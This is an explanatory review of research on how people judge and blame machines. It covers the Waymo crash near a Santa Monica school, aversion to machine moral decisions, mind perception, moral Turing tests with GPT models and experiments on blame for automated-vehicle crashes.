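# How people respond to machine behaviour: evidence from descriptive ethics, moral psychology and computational social choice

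## What the three approaches study and measure

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical decision-making into machines, such as self-driving cars or programs that match kidney donors with patients. Many researchers start from a moral theory and try to turn it into code. Others measure how people judge machines, what people want machines to do, and how machines change people's own conduct. They draw on descriptive ethics, the study of people's actual moral beliefs, judgements and conduct, and on moral psychology, the study of the mental processes behind those judgements and conduct. They also draw on computational social choice, the study of rules and algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one collective decision.

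### One crash, different questions

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five queuing cars and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, with nobody aboard, was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

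Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the approach speed as given. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into the wider question of whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time.

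The right amount of caution is partly a moral question. A normative ethicist, who studies what is right and wrong regardless of what people believe, would ask how much delay to traffic a given cut in the risk to children is worth. A researcher in descriptive ethics would ask how many people think 17 mph was too fast for that street, and whether parents answer differently from robotaxi passengers. A moral psychologist would want to know why they answer as they do, and would ask whether the same people would forgive a human driver who braked later and hit the girl harder, and whether they blame the car, the company or the adult who let her out in the queue.

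Computational social choice studies how to make collective decisions when people disagree, as they do about robotaxis near schools. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that school districts in Atlanta and Austin had asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Someone who takes a robotaxi to work at eight might well prefer a lower speed limit to a ban. A social choice theorist asks which procedure should turn such preferences into one rule for every car in the fleet.

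### Starting from a theory and starting from people

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, sort machine ethics by where a system gets its moral guidance. In "top-down" work, programmers supply the principle. They may encode a rule, such as Kant's demand that one act only on maxims one could will as universal laws, or have the machine choose the action it estimates would produce the most total well-being. Some try to model virtues such as courage. In "bottom-up" work, the machine learns from examples, which may come from experts or from surveys of the public.

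Kidney exchange shows how normative principles and data on public attitudes can be combined. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney does not match, so an algorithm looks for swaps among such pairs. A programmer can tell it to maximise the number of transplants, but Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computational ethics* that several solutions may reach the same maximum and give the kidneys to different people. They propose letting a normative principle set the goal and using data on which features of patients matter to the public to break the ties. They also warn that a priority for patients in good general health might look reasonable in a survey but work against poorer patients, who tend to have more other illnesses.

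A designer who consults the public still has moral choices to make. Seth Baum (2020) names three: whose views count, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's opinions cannot replace the weighing of moral considerations and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. Finding that most people want a machine to do something also does not, by itself, show that the machine ought to do it.

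### How the empirical work developed

Machine ethics took shape in the mid-2000s, and its early debates were mostly about what kind of moral agent a machine could be. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor drew up a four-level scale that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still uses. The first level covers machines that merely have ethical effects, such as the robot jockeys that replaced child jockeys in Qatari camel races. The second covers machines with safe conduct built in, such as an autopilot. The third, which most builders aimed for, covers machines that represent ethical considerations and calculate with them. The fourth covers full ethical agents, and the standard example is an ordinary adult.

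Driverless cars brought public opinion into the debate in the 2010s. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected millions of people's answers about whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid a crash. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) gives a practical reason for asking. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers but buyers reject them because they dislike how the cars settle such dilemmas, the lives the cars could have saved are lost. Pedestrians and cyclists bear part of the risk without buying a car, which is a reason to ask them too.

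In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called for a science that would study intelligent machines as a class of actors, much as ethologists study animals. The engineers who build a system usually test whether it does its intended job, and few of them have training in behavioural experiments. Companies keep much of their code secret, and even open code may not reveal what a system will do in use. Outsiders therefore have to observe its inputs and outputs.

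The proposal borrowed four questions from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how an individual acquires it, what function sustains it, and how its evolutionary history shaped it. A machine's behaviour may serve a commercial function. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that, without regulation, cars that do not prioritise their passengers' safety may sell less well, so market pressure alone could spread one answer to a moral dilemma. They wanted researchers to study single machines, groups of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people, using randomised experiments, observation and population statistics. Research on people's responses falls mainly under the study of mixed groups, where a machine can alter what people believe and do, and people's reactions can influence the machine's design.

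Language models then let researchers study machines that ordinary people talk to. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative US survey in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning capable of positive and negative experiences, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was sentient. Much of the older evidence concerns "a robot" or "an AI" in the abstract, and it is unclear how well it applies to systems that people use every day.

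### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and observed impact

A stated preference is what a person says they want or approve, usually in a survey. Bonnefon and colleagues review a survey that asked a representative sample of US drivers how safe a self-driving car would have to be. The drivers demanded far more safety than the average human driver provides. But the median respondent also claimed to be among the best 25% of drivers, so the demand rested partly on a mistaken idea of human driving. Wording also matters, because people may answer differently when they imagine being the passenger rather than the pedestrian. The main danger with a stated preference is that people give up nothing by stating one, and their answers can reflect the question or a false belief more than a settled wish.

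A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want when those choices have real consequences. Economists often study revealed preferences with games played for money. In a trust game, one player decides whether to trust a second, who can then return the favour or keep the gain. In a 2021 experiment, second players expected as much cooperation from machines as from humans, but 75% returned the favour when a human had trusted them and only 34% did so when a machine had.

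Players' choices alone don't show that people care less about treating machines fairly, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. This is a general problem with revealed preferences. A machine has no use for money, and in a survey of 160 experiments on people and machines, 82% of the instructions didn't explain what would happen to the machine's earnings. Some players may have been unkind to the machine, while others may have thought they weren't depriving anyone of money.

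Observed impact is a measured change in people's judgement, conduct or welfare that a machine's behaviour causes. Road injuries are the plainest example, but crash counts are easy to misread. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and another 186 by early October 2026. The company was also putting more cars on the road, so the count alone cannot show that the cars became more dangerous. A driverless car's involvement in a crash also does not mean that it caused the crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes across the country and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

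The important comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The review of individual crashes is consistent with these estimates. But experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times cautioned that the data come from limited operating conditions, so the percentages may not hold on roads and in weather where the cars have rarely driven.

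### Scenario experiments and pairwise comparisons

In a scenario experiment, people judge short written cases that differ in one controlled detail. To learn whether people judge machines more harshly than humans, a researcher could write two versions of the Santa Monica crash that differ only in whether a person or a computer is driving. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, attitude to technology and everything else, so a reliable difference in their ratings must come from the change in the text.

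It is harder to tell exactly what changed in the participant's mind, because the words "self-driving car" may also bring to mind a rich company or an untested product. Participants also read about a crash on a screen rather than witnessing one.

A pairwise comparison asks a person to choose between two options described by their features. It suits problems with many considerations at once. The Moral Machine varied nine, which gave millions of possible scenarios, far more than any one person could judge. Researchers get round this by showing each person a few pairs and fitting a preference model, a formula that predicts choices in new cases. In a simple version every feature x has a weight w, and an option's score is the weighted sum:

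U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The chance that someone picks option A over option B is then 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)). It is one half when the scores U_A and U_B are equal, and rises towards one as A's lead grows. If the features were injuries and minutes of delay, the ratio of their weights would show how much delay people accept to prevent an injury.

The model can only include the factors that researchers put into it. The Moral Machine, for instance, described collisions as unavoidable, while a real car has to act on probabilities. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that varying the probability of a collision would have been more realistic.

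### Mind perception

Many of these judgements seem to depend on what sort of mind people see in a machine. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet, across all 78 possible pairs. Each survey covered a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or a personal judgement about the characters. They collected 2,399 completed surveys.

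Ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups, which the team named experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and other feelings, while agency covers self-control, memory, planning and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. How much punishment people thought a character deserved for causing a death correlated strongly with its agency (0.82) and weakly with its experience (0.22). Their reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its experience (0.85) and weakly with its agency (0.26).

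These are correlations over only 13 characters, and experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings, against 8% for agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called it "premature" to conclude that people divide mental life into two parts; the two-part division may only describe how people tell one kind of being from another. Other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions. Research on machines still usually starts with agency and experience, because they separate whether a thing can be held to account from whether it can suffer.

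Ladak and colleagues applied it to current systems. They had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100, with each person rating 13 of the 26. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They gave a Tesla in "Full Self-Driving" mode about as much moral agency, meaning the capacity to do right or wrong, as a chimpanzee, though less than a corporation. They rated Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest of the AI systems on planning and self-control but fairly low on moral agency. Moral agency ratings evidently depend on more than how well people think a system can plan and control itself. One of the two questions behind the moral agency score asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and people can picture a car harming someone far more easily than a board-game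 program.

### Machines as agents, patients and proxies

Researchers study other responses besides blame. Bonnefon and colleagues divide the literature by the part a machine plays in a moral situation. They state explicitly that their labels for these parts organise findings about people and are not claims about what machines are.

A machine acts as a moral agent when its decisions affect people, even if it contains no moral principle. A diagnostic program that misses a cancer, for example, does harm through error. Researchers ask how many mistakes people will tolerate from such machines and whom they blame. Other machines, such as kidney-matching algorithms, have to settle conflicts between people's interests, and researchers ask what priorities the public would set for them.

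The machine is in the role of moral patient when others act on it. Participants in one study showed physical signs of discomfort as they watched someone punch and choke a toy-like dinosaur robot, although people know that robots feel no pain. The trust game also puts the machine in this role, since it measures how people treat a machine that has treated them well.

A machine is a moral proxy when one person deals with another through it. A seller who lets an algorithm set prices may collude with competitors without having agreed to, and someone who wants to cheat may find it easier to give software a goal and let it choose the method. People can also disguise themselves by having a machine rewrite their messages or alter their voice. Call centres can already remove a worker's foreign accent, which lowers the chance of racist abuse from customers but does not reduce their prejudice.

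## Scenario experiments on whether people accept moral decisions by machines

Surveys about whom a driverless car should spare presuppose that the car may decide. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) asked whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. They ran scenario experiments with online participants in the United States and Canada, usually aiming for about 120 people per version of a scenario. In most experiments, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision. Participants then rated how far they agreed that this decider was appropriate, should be the one to decide, and should be forbidden from deciding. The ratings gave a permissibility score from 1 to 5. Bigman and Gray defined aversion as a lower score for the machine than for an adult human.

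### The gap between human and machine deciders

The scenarios came from driving, criminal justice, medicine and war. In the medical scenario, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp makes the decision and chooses to operate. In the military scenario, a colonel or a computer orders a drone strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

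| Decision | Outcome in the text | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery | Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery | Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike | Four children die, the target escapes | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The human scored higher every time, by between 0.6 and 1.6 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of experiment. An expectation that machines decide badly does not seem to explain the gap fully, because in the surgery and drone scenarios the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result, and the gap remained even when Jason recovered. In a further drone experiment, both the colonel and the computer scored higher after a successful strike than after a failed one, but the gap between them did not reliably change.

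Participants preferred the human to the machine, but they did not always reject the machine outright. When Jason died, even Dr Jones scored below the midpoint of the scale, so participants had doubts about a doctor making that decision too. The driving program scored close to the midpoint.

### What perceived mind explains

Participants in most of the experiments also rated the decider's agency and experience, the two dimensions of mind perception. The parole computer scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while a human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to calculate how much of the permissibility gap remained after accounting for these ratings. For parole, the gap shrank from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. For the failed surgery, no reliable gap remained.

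This fits the idea that people object to machines because machines lack a full mind, but doesn't prove it, because the same people gave both sets of ratings. Someone who objects to a parole computer for another reason, such as distrust of the agency that runs it, might also give it lower ratings for thinking and feeling.

A stronger test is to change how much mind people perceive in the decision-maker and see whether permissibility ratings change too. Bigman and Gray tried this with a human and a machine. The colonel's permissibility score was 3.24 when they described him as having a high capacity for emotion and 2.76 when they described that capacity as low. A high capacity for thought had a similar effect. For the machine, they played a recording in which HealthComp spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, while a control group heard it deny having emotions in a flat voice.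 The expressive recording raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine unsettles people, and that this cancelled out any benefit. The recording may also have failed to convince many people, since 1.95 on a five-point scale is still very low. The capacity to feel matters when people judge a human decider, but there is little evidence that making a machine seem to feel makes it more acceptable.

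### What reduced the aversion

Limiting the machine to advice helped. Of 100 people asked who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 chose Dr Jones advised by HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone. (Whether people then make good use of such advice is a separate question.)

Greater expertise also made participants more accepting of HealthComp, but only when they compared it directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. Other participants read about only one decider and were told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. For them, raising the decider's success rate from 75% to 95% made no reliable difference to permissibility ratings.

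It made no reliable difference for the doctor either, which suggests that the permissibility questions mostly measure people's views on who has the standing to decide, and only weakly their views on who would decide well. People choosing between two deciders for Jason have to weigh a 20-point difference in success, which people rating a single decider can ignore. An experimenter using the same story can therefore find either strong aversion to the machine or a majority in favour of it, depending on the question.

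### Moral aversion and algorithm aversion

Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not compare moral decisions with non-moral ones, so part of what they found could be a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for forecasters who choose a human over an algorithm even though the algorithm predicts better. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers apply the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others have since extended it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Most of the experiments in the table do not measure algorithm aversion on the strict definition, because neither decider does better than the other, but that definition does cover the 28% who chose a doctor with a 75% success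 rate over a machine with a 95% success rate.

Algorithm aversion also varies considerably. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, a study of sports predictions, reviews evidence that aversion is stronger towards robots than towards software, and that it depends on the stakes and on how subjective people think the task is. For example, people resist algorithms more for dating advice than for data analysis. Decisions about parole or a child's surgery have high stakes and look subjective, so this wider research would predict strong aversion to machines making them even if people did not treat moral decisions differently from other decisions.

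Bonnefon and colleagues cite several studies in which groups at risk of biased human decisions were the most willing to let a machine decide, apparently because they were worried enough about how humans would treat them to take the chance. An average score for the public can hide this difference, even though these groups may have the most to gain or lose.

The preference for humans may also have exceptions. A paper by Laakasuo, discussed in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. The Institute treats the finding as provisional. If it holds up, people may object less to a machine that protects someone's choice than to one that decides for them.

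### Rival explanations

Machines may put people off because they lack feeling, but also because people expect them to weigh consequences coldly. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect artificial advisors to lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and that they distrust advisors who reason this way. On this account, people object to machines because of a stereotype about how machines reason, and would object just as much to a human who reasoned that way.

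Another possible explanation, which comes mainly from medicine, is that people think a machine misses what is unique about a person. *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, summarises experiments by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge on what they call "uniqueness neglect". When AI provided care, people were less likely to use it, were willing to pay less for it, and responded less to differences in how well providers performed. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that patients who prefer a doctor for this reason rarely ask how well doctors allow for individual circumstances.

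These explanations are easy to confuse because a typical description of a machine fits all of them. Some of Bigman and Gray's texts described the computer as "statistics-based", good at rational thinking and "totally lacking in emotional compassion". A reader could object to the missing compassion, to the calculation or to the use of statistics about other patients. Bigman and Gray repeated the drone experiment without the line about compassion and still found a large gap, so that line didn't create the aversion. But readers may well have made the same assumptions anyway.

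To separate the explanations, an experimenter would keep the decision and its outcome fixed and vary three details independently: whether the decider can feel, whether it justifies the decision by counting consequences or by a principle such as not using a child as a means, and whether it examined this patient's particular circumstances. Each version would need a human and a machine decider. It would not be enough to find that a warmer machine scores higher, because a warmer colonel also scores higher. The test is whether the *gap* between human and machine narrows:

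gap = (average score for the human) − (average score for the machine)

If close attention to Jason's case closes the gap and an expressive voice doesn't, uniqueness is the better explanation. If the gap disappears once both deciders give the same principled reason, people were mainly objecting to the reasoning they expected from a machine. If some gap remains after all three changes, people object to something else, perhaps that no one can answer for the decision. The expressive-voice experiment had no human condition, so it covers only a small part of this design.

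### How good a machine has to be

Several policy reports say driverless cars must at least be safer than the average human driver to be acceptable, but the public tends to ask for more. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a survey of a representative German sample about predicting who will default on a loan or commit another crime. Respondents believed that human experts get 20 to 30% of these predictions wrong, but they would accept a machine only if it was wrong less than 10% of the time. The experts' real error rate is probably higher than respondents thought.

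People who underestimate how often humans make mistakes hold machines to a stricter standard than they intend. Suppose a person wants a machine to make at most a fraction *k* of the mistakes that humans make. If humans make mistakes at rate *h*, the limit should be *k* × *h*. But if the person believes the human rate is *b*, they set the limit at *k* × *b*, which is too low when *b* is lower than *h*.

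Suppose experts are wrong 40% of the time, but a respondent thinks they are wrong 25% of the time. If the respondent demands a machine with an error rate of no more than 10%, they mean to remove three-fifths of the mistakes but are actually asking to remove three-quarters. They would reject a machine that was wrong 15% of the time, even though it would prevent more than half of the experts' mistakes.

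The distortion is larger for driving. The median US driver surveyed claimed to be in the safest quarter, and respondents also estimated that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. If the average driver's crash rate is 100, that puts their own at about 33. A car with a rate of 50 would halve crashes if it replaced average drivers, yet these respondents would see it as more dangerous than driving themselves. They also wanted the car to be significantly safer than they were. If that means half their supposed crash rate, the car's rate could be no higher than about 17. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would put them at 18 on the same scale, just above that limit.

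People also seem to hold machines to a near-perfect standard. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that automated systems don't make mistakes. Someone with this expectation takes one error as a sign that the whole system is unsound, but blames a human's error on circumstances. Similarly, patients complain that they can't follow how medical AI reaches its recommendations, but they overestimate how well they understand their doctors' reasoning.

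People can reasonably want a safety margin, because a new technology may have unknown faults and an error in one machine may repeat in every copy. Accurate information about human performance would correct *b* and leave *k* to the person's own judgement. But it might not settle whether they want a machine to decide, since people who knew that doctors succeed 75% of the time still gave HealthComp little credit for succeeding 95% of the time.

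### Machines that check conduct against settled rules

Moral work in organisations often consists of applying rules that someone else has made. For example, when a clothing company promises not to use forced labour, somebody has to check its suppliers. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this moral compliance and ask whether people accept a machine doing it.

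In the first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that had put either an AI system named Evalu8 or one of its executives in charge of checking that its manufacturing was ethical. The AI and the executive had the same training and tasks, and participants read that the company had financial incentives to cut corners. Participants were slightly more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The same was true of milk and T-shirts in an experiment with 396 Australian students. The difference was larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21), where the measure combined willingness to use the bank with how appropriate people found the checker's actions.

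Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people suspect an AI less of ulterior motives. Participants in the bank experiment did rate the AI's ulterior motives lower, at 3.02 against 4.36 for the executive. To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants in the next experiment that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethical rules. If suspicion of motives drives the effect, the AI's advantage should disappear when people suspect both checkers equally. Purchase intentions fell sharply with either checker, but the AI kept the same small lead. Participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so the experiment could not show whether equal suspicion would remove that lead.

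These experiments also compared the AI with an unusually unappealing human. The executive worked for a firm that paid its executives according to profit, whereas Dr Jones had nothing to gain from operating on Jason. A preference for the AI may therefore reflect people's views of executives more than their views of machines.

The last experiment dealt with part of this problem. It dropped the word "executive" and named the human Everett. On a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), 302 Americans rated whether he or Evalu8 would produce more ethical outcomes. Half the participants read that the job was to apply existing labour standards, and half that it was to set them. The average was 46.9 for applying standards and 34.5 for setting them.

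The aversion persisted when the machine had to make the moral decision and largely disappeared when the machine only had to check compliance. The clear preference for AI also disappeared. The average of 46.9 is slightly on the human side, but answers varied so widely that it is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The change of question may account for some of the difference, because the earlier experiments asked mainly about buying a product and this one asked about ethical outcomes.

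Participants also explained their answers. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the decision group. In the decision group, 52% said that moral situations need a human, compared with 33% of the compliance group. The second category combines emotion, subjectivity and complexity, so we can't tell from it which of the rival explanations people had in mind.

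### Moral Turing Tests

A participant who rates a machine's moral decision poorly may dislike the decision or the fact that a machine made it. Researchers can separate these reasons by using written moral reasoning, because they can hide who wrote it.

In a standard Turing Test, a machine passes if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, but noted that a machine could fail it by giving noticeably better answers than a person. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answer is morally better and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

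Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with GPT-4, a leading language model of the time. They analysed answers from 286 of the 299 US adults who completed the survey. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

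Participants compared the passages for quality before they learned that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the student's, but saw no reliable difference in compassion. On average, they agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. Only seven people guessed that any of the passages had a non-human source, so prejudice against machines can hardly have affected these ratings.

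Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. 80% of participants were right more than half the time, although the researchers had expected them to do no better than chance. Most participants cited word choice and length, and GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the others. The higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped participants identify them.

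Undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course are an undemanding comparison. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a later experiment in which people rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, slightly above that of a representative American sample and of an expert ethicist. In the earlier experiment, the participants who had preferred GPT-4's passages were still, on average, fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice. They did not rate the passages again after learning about the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much labelling the passages as AI-written would have changed their ratings.

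### Telling quality from prejudice about the source

In *A moral Turing test*, a study with a co-author at Google DeepMind, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models of the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. Two new groups, 153 people in all, read the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reasons. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

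Participants correctly guessed whether a human or the AI had written an answer 64% of the time in the group that read davinci-002's answers and 71% in the group that read davinci-003's. They agreed more with the humans' answers on non-moral questions and more with the AI's on personal dilemmas. But in all three kinds of scenario, they agreed more with answers they believed humans had written.

Both results can hold at once, because people guess wrong and may credit humans with the machine answers they like. Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each source, in which 70% of guesses are correct:

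| True author | Taken for human | Taken for AI | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 answers, 55% agreement | 30 answers, 40% agreement | 50.5% |
| AI | 30 answers, 80% agreement | 70 answers, 50% agreement | 59% |
| Both | 62.5% | 47% | |

Participants here agree more with AI by true author (59% against 50.5%), and more with humans by believed author (62.5% against 47%).

Garcia and colleagues report such a pattern for personal dilemmas, but it depends on pooling the two groups, since neither clearly showed both preferences on its own. The preference for AI-written answers was significant only with davinci-003, and the preference for supposedly human answers only with davinci-002. In the pooled data, the link between believed authorship and agreement was strongest for non-moral questions and weakest for impersonal dilemmas.

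The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer. A person might reject an answer because they think an AI wrote it, or decide that an AI wrote it because they find it repellent. Participants' reactions to certain words make the second possibility a serious one. They tended to disagree with answers that used words like "save", "lives" and "deaths". In another set of answers, which the researchers had made more human-like by shortening them and adding typos, participants also took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of AI. They seem to have shared the stereotype of AI as a cold calculator, although neither model was more utilitarian than the human writers, and davinci-003 was less utilitarian than they were in personal dilemmas.

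An experimenter can remove the ambiguity by randomly assigning half the readers of each text to see the label "written by a person" and half to see "written by an AI", regardless of who wrote it. The effect of the label is then the difference in agreement between readers who saw the same text with different labels. The difference in quality is the difference in agreement between human and AI texts with the same label. Aharoni and colleagues' blind ratings measure quality well but not the effect of the label. Garcia and colleagues measure readers' beliefs about who wrote a text, which are hard to separate from their reactions to it.

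Some readers should see no label, to help show why ratings differ between the two labels: people may mark down what they think is a machine's work or mark up what they think is a person's. Garcia and colleagues cite research on advertisements and other persuasive writing in which people often rated AI texts above human ones. Revealing who wrote each text narrowed this difference but left the ratings of the AI texts unchanged, so readers were favouring humans, with no sign that they were penalising the machine.

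## Scenario experiments on blame and outrage when machines cause harm

People judge machines more harshly than humans for some harms and less harshly for others. Readers of crash stories tend to blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. But when a car and its human driver both fail to prevent a crash, readers blame the human more. Readers are also less outraged when an algorithm discriminates against women or minorities than when a person does.

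Bonnefon and colleagues describe all three findings in their review and say that nobody yet knows why blame for crashes reverses. Differences between laboratories are unlikely to fully explain this, because the review cites the same book, Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines*, for both the harsh judgements of crashes and the mild judgements of discrimination. The book's experiments randomly assigned 5,904 people to read about either a human or a machine.

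### When the car drives alone

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 317 people five short stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. Some participants read about a human driver and others about a machine. The situations were simple, complex (needing more skill) or novel (needing a response that earlier driving would not have taught). Participants rated how much the driver was to blame on a scale from 1 to 100.

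The type of situation had the largest effect on blame, which averaged about 73 on a 100-point scale in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants also blamed machines more than humans overall, though the result for simple situations was inconclusive. In another experiment, 198 other people also blamed machines more. Franklin and colleagues accept that the difference may look small, but they argue, without having tested it, that press coverage and conversation would magnify it because people tend to adopt the majority view around them.

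Franklin and colleagues considered whether people blame the car more because they expect it to drive better. But participants who had read about machines said they had expected a mistake more often than those who had read about humans. The researchers leave open the possibility that participants blamed the car more because they thought a machine *ought* to drive better before it is allowed on the road.

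### When the car and the driver both fail

Many cars on the road share control with a person, who either watches the car drive and must take over when needed, or drives while the car steps in only during an emergency. Awad and Levine (2020) ran five experiments on such cars, published as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In the main story, whichever is driving stays on course towards a pedestrian, the other does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how much the person and the car were each to blame and how far each had caused the death.

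*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the average for every type of car. These averages come from the second experiment and combine blame with causal responsibility. The right-hand column covers answers about either the car or its manufacturer.

| Who controls the car | Human in the car | Car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
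| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 70.2 | 59.5 |

When a human and a machine share the driving, the machine's score is 16 to 27 points lower than when it drives alone, while the human's score hardly changes. Even a passenger with no control over a fully automated car gets a score of 32.6.

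A driver alone and a machine alone received almost exactly the same blame. This experiment therefore reproduced the heavier blame for humans in joint failures, but not the heavier blame for machines that crash alone. The reversal appears only in comparisons between separate experiments with different stories.

The first experiment also included cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers. The two humans scored 73.5 and 74.0, about the same as a human driving alone in the second experiment, so participants were evidently not dividing a fixed amount of blame among everyone involved. The two machines scored 67.5 and 68.5, well above a machine paired with a human, so a human partner lowers a machine's score much more than another machine does.

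When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the other would have missed, participants blamed the driver who swerved. Awad and Levine found no reliable difference between humans and machines in these cases.

The size of the joint-failure effect depends heavily on who is surveyed. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two experiments, which recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk. In the fourth, which presented the story as a news article to people from the same marketplace, the gap was 10.7 points. The fifth used the same articles with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, and the gap fell to 2.6 points. This smaller gap was still statistically reliable, and the human got more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

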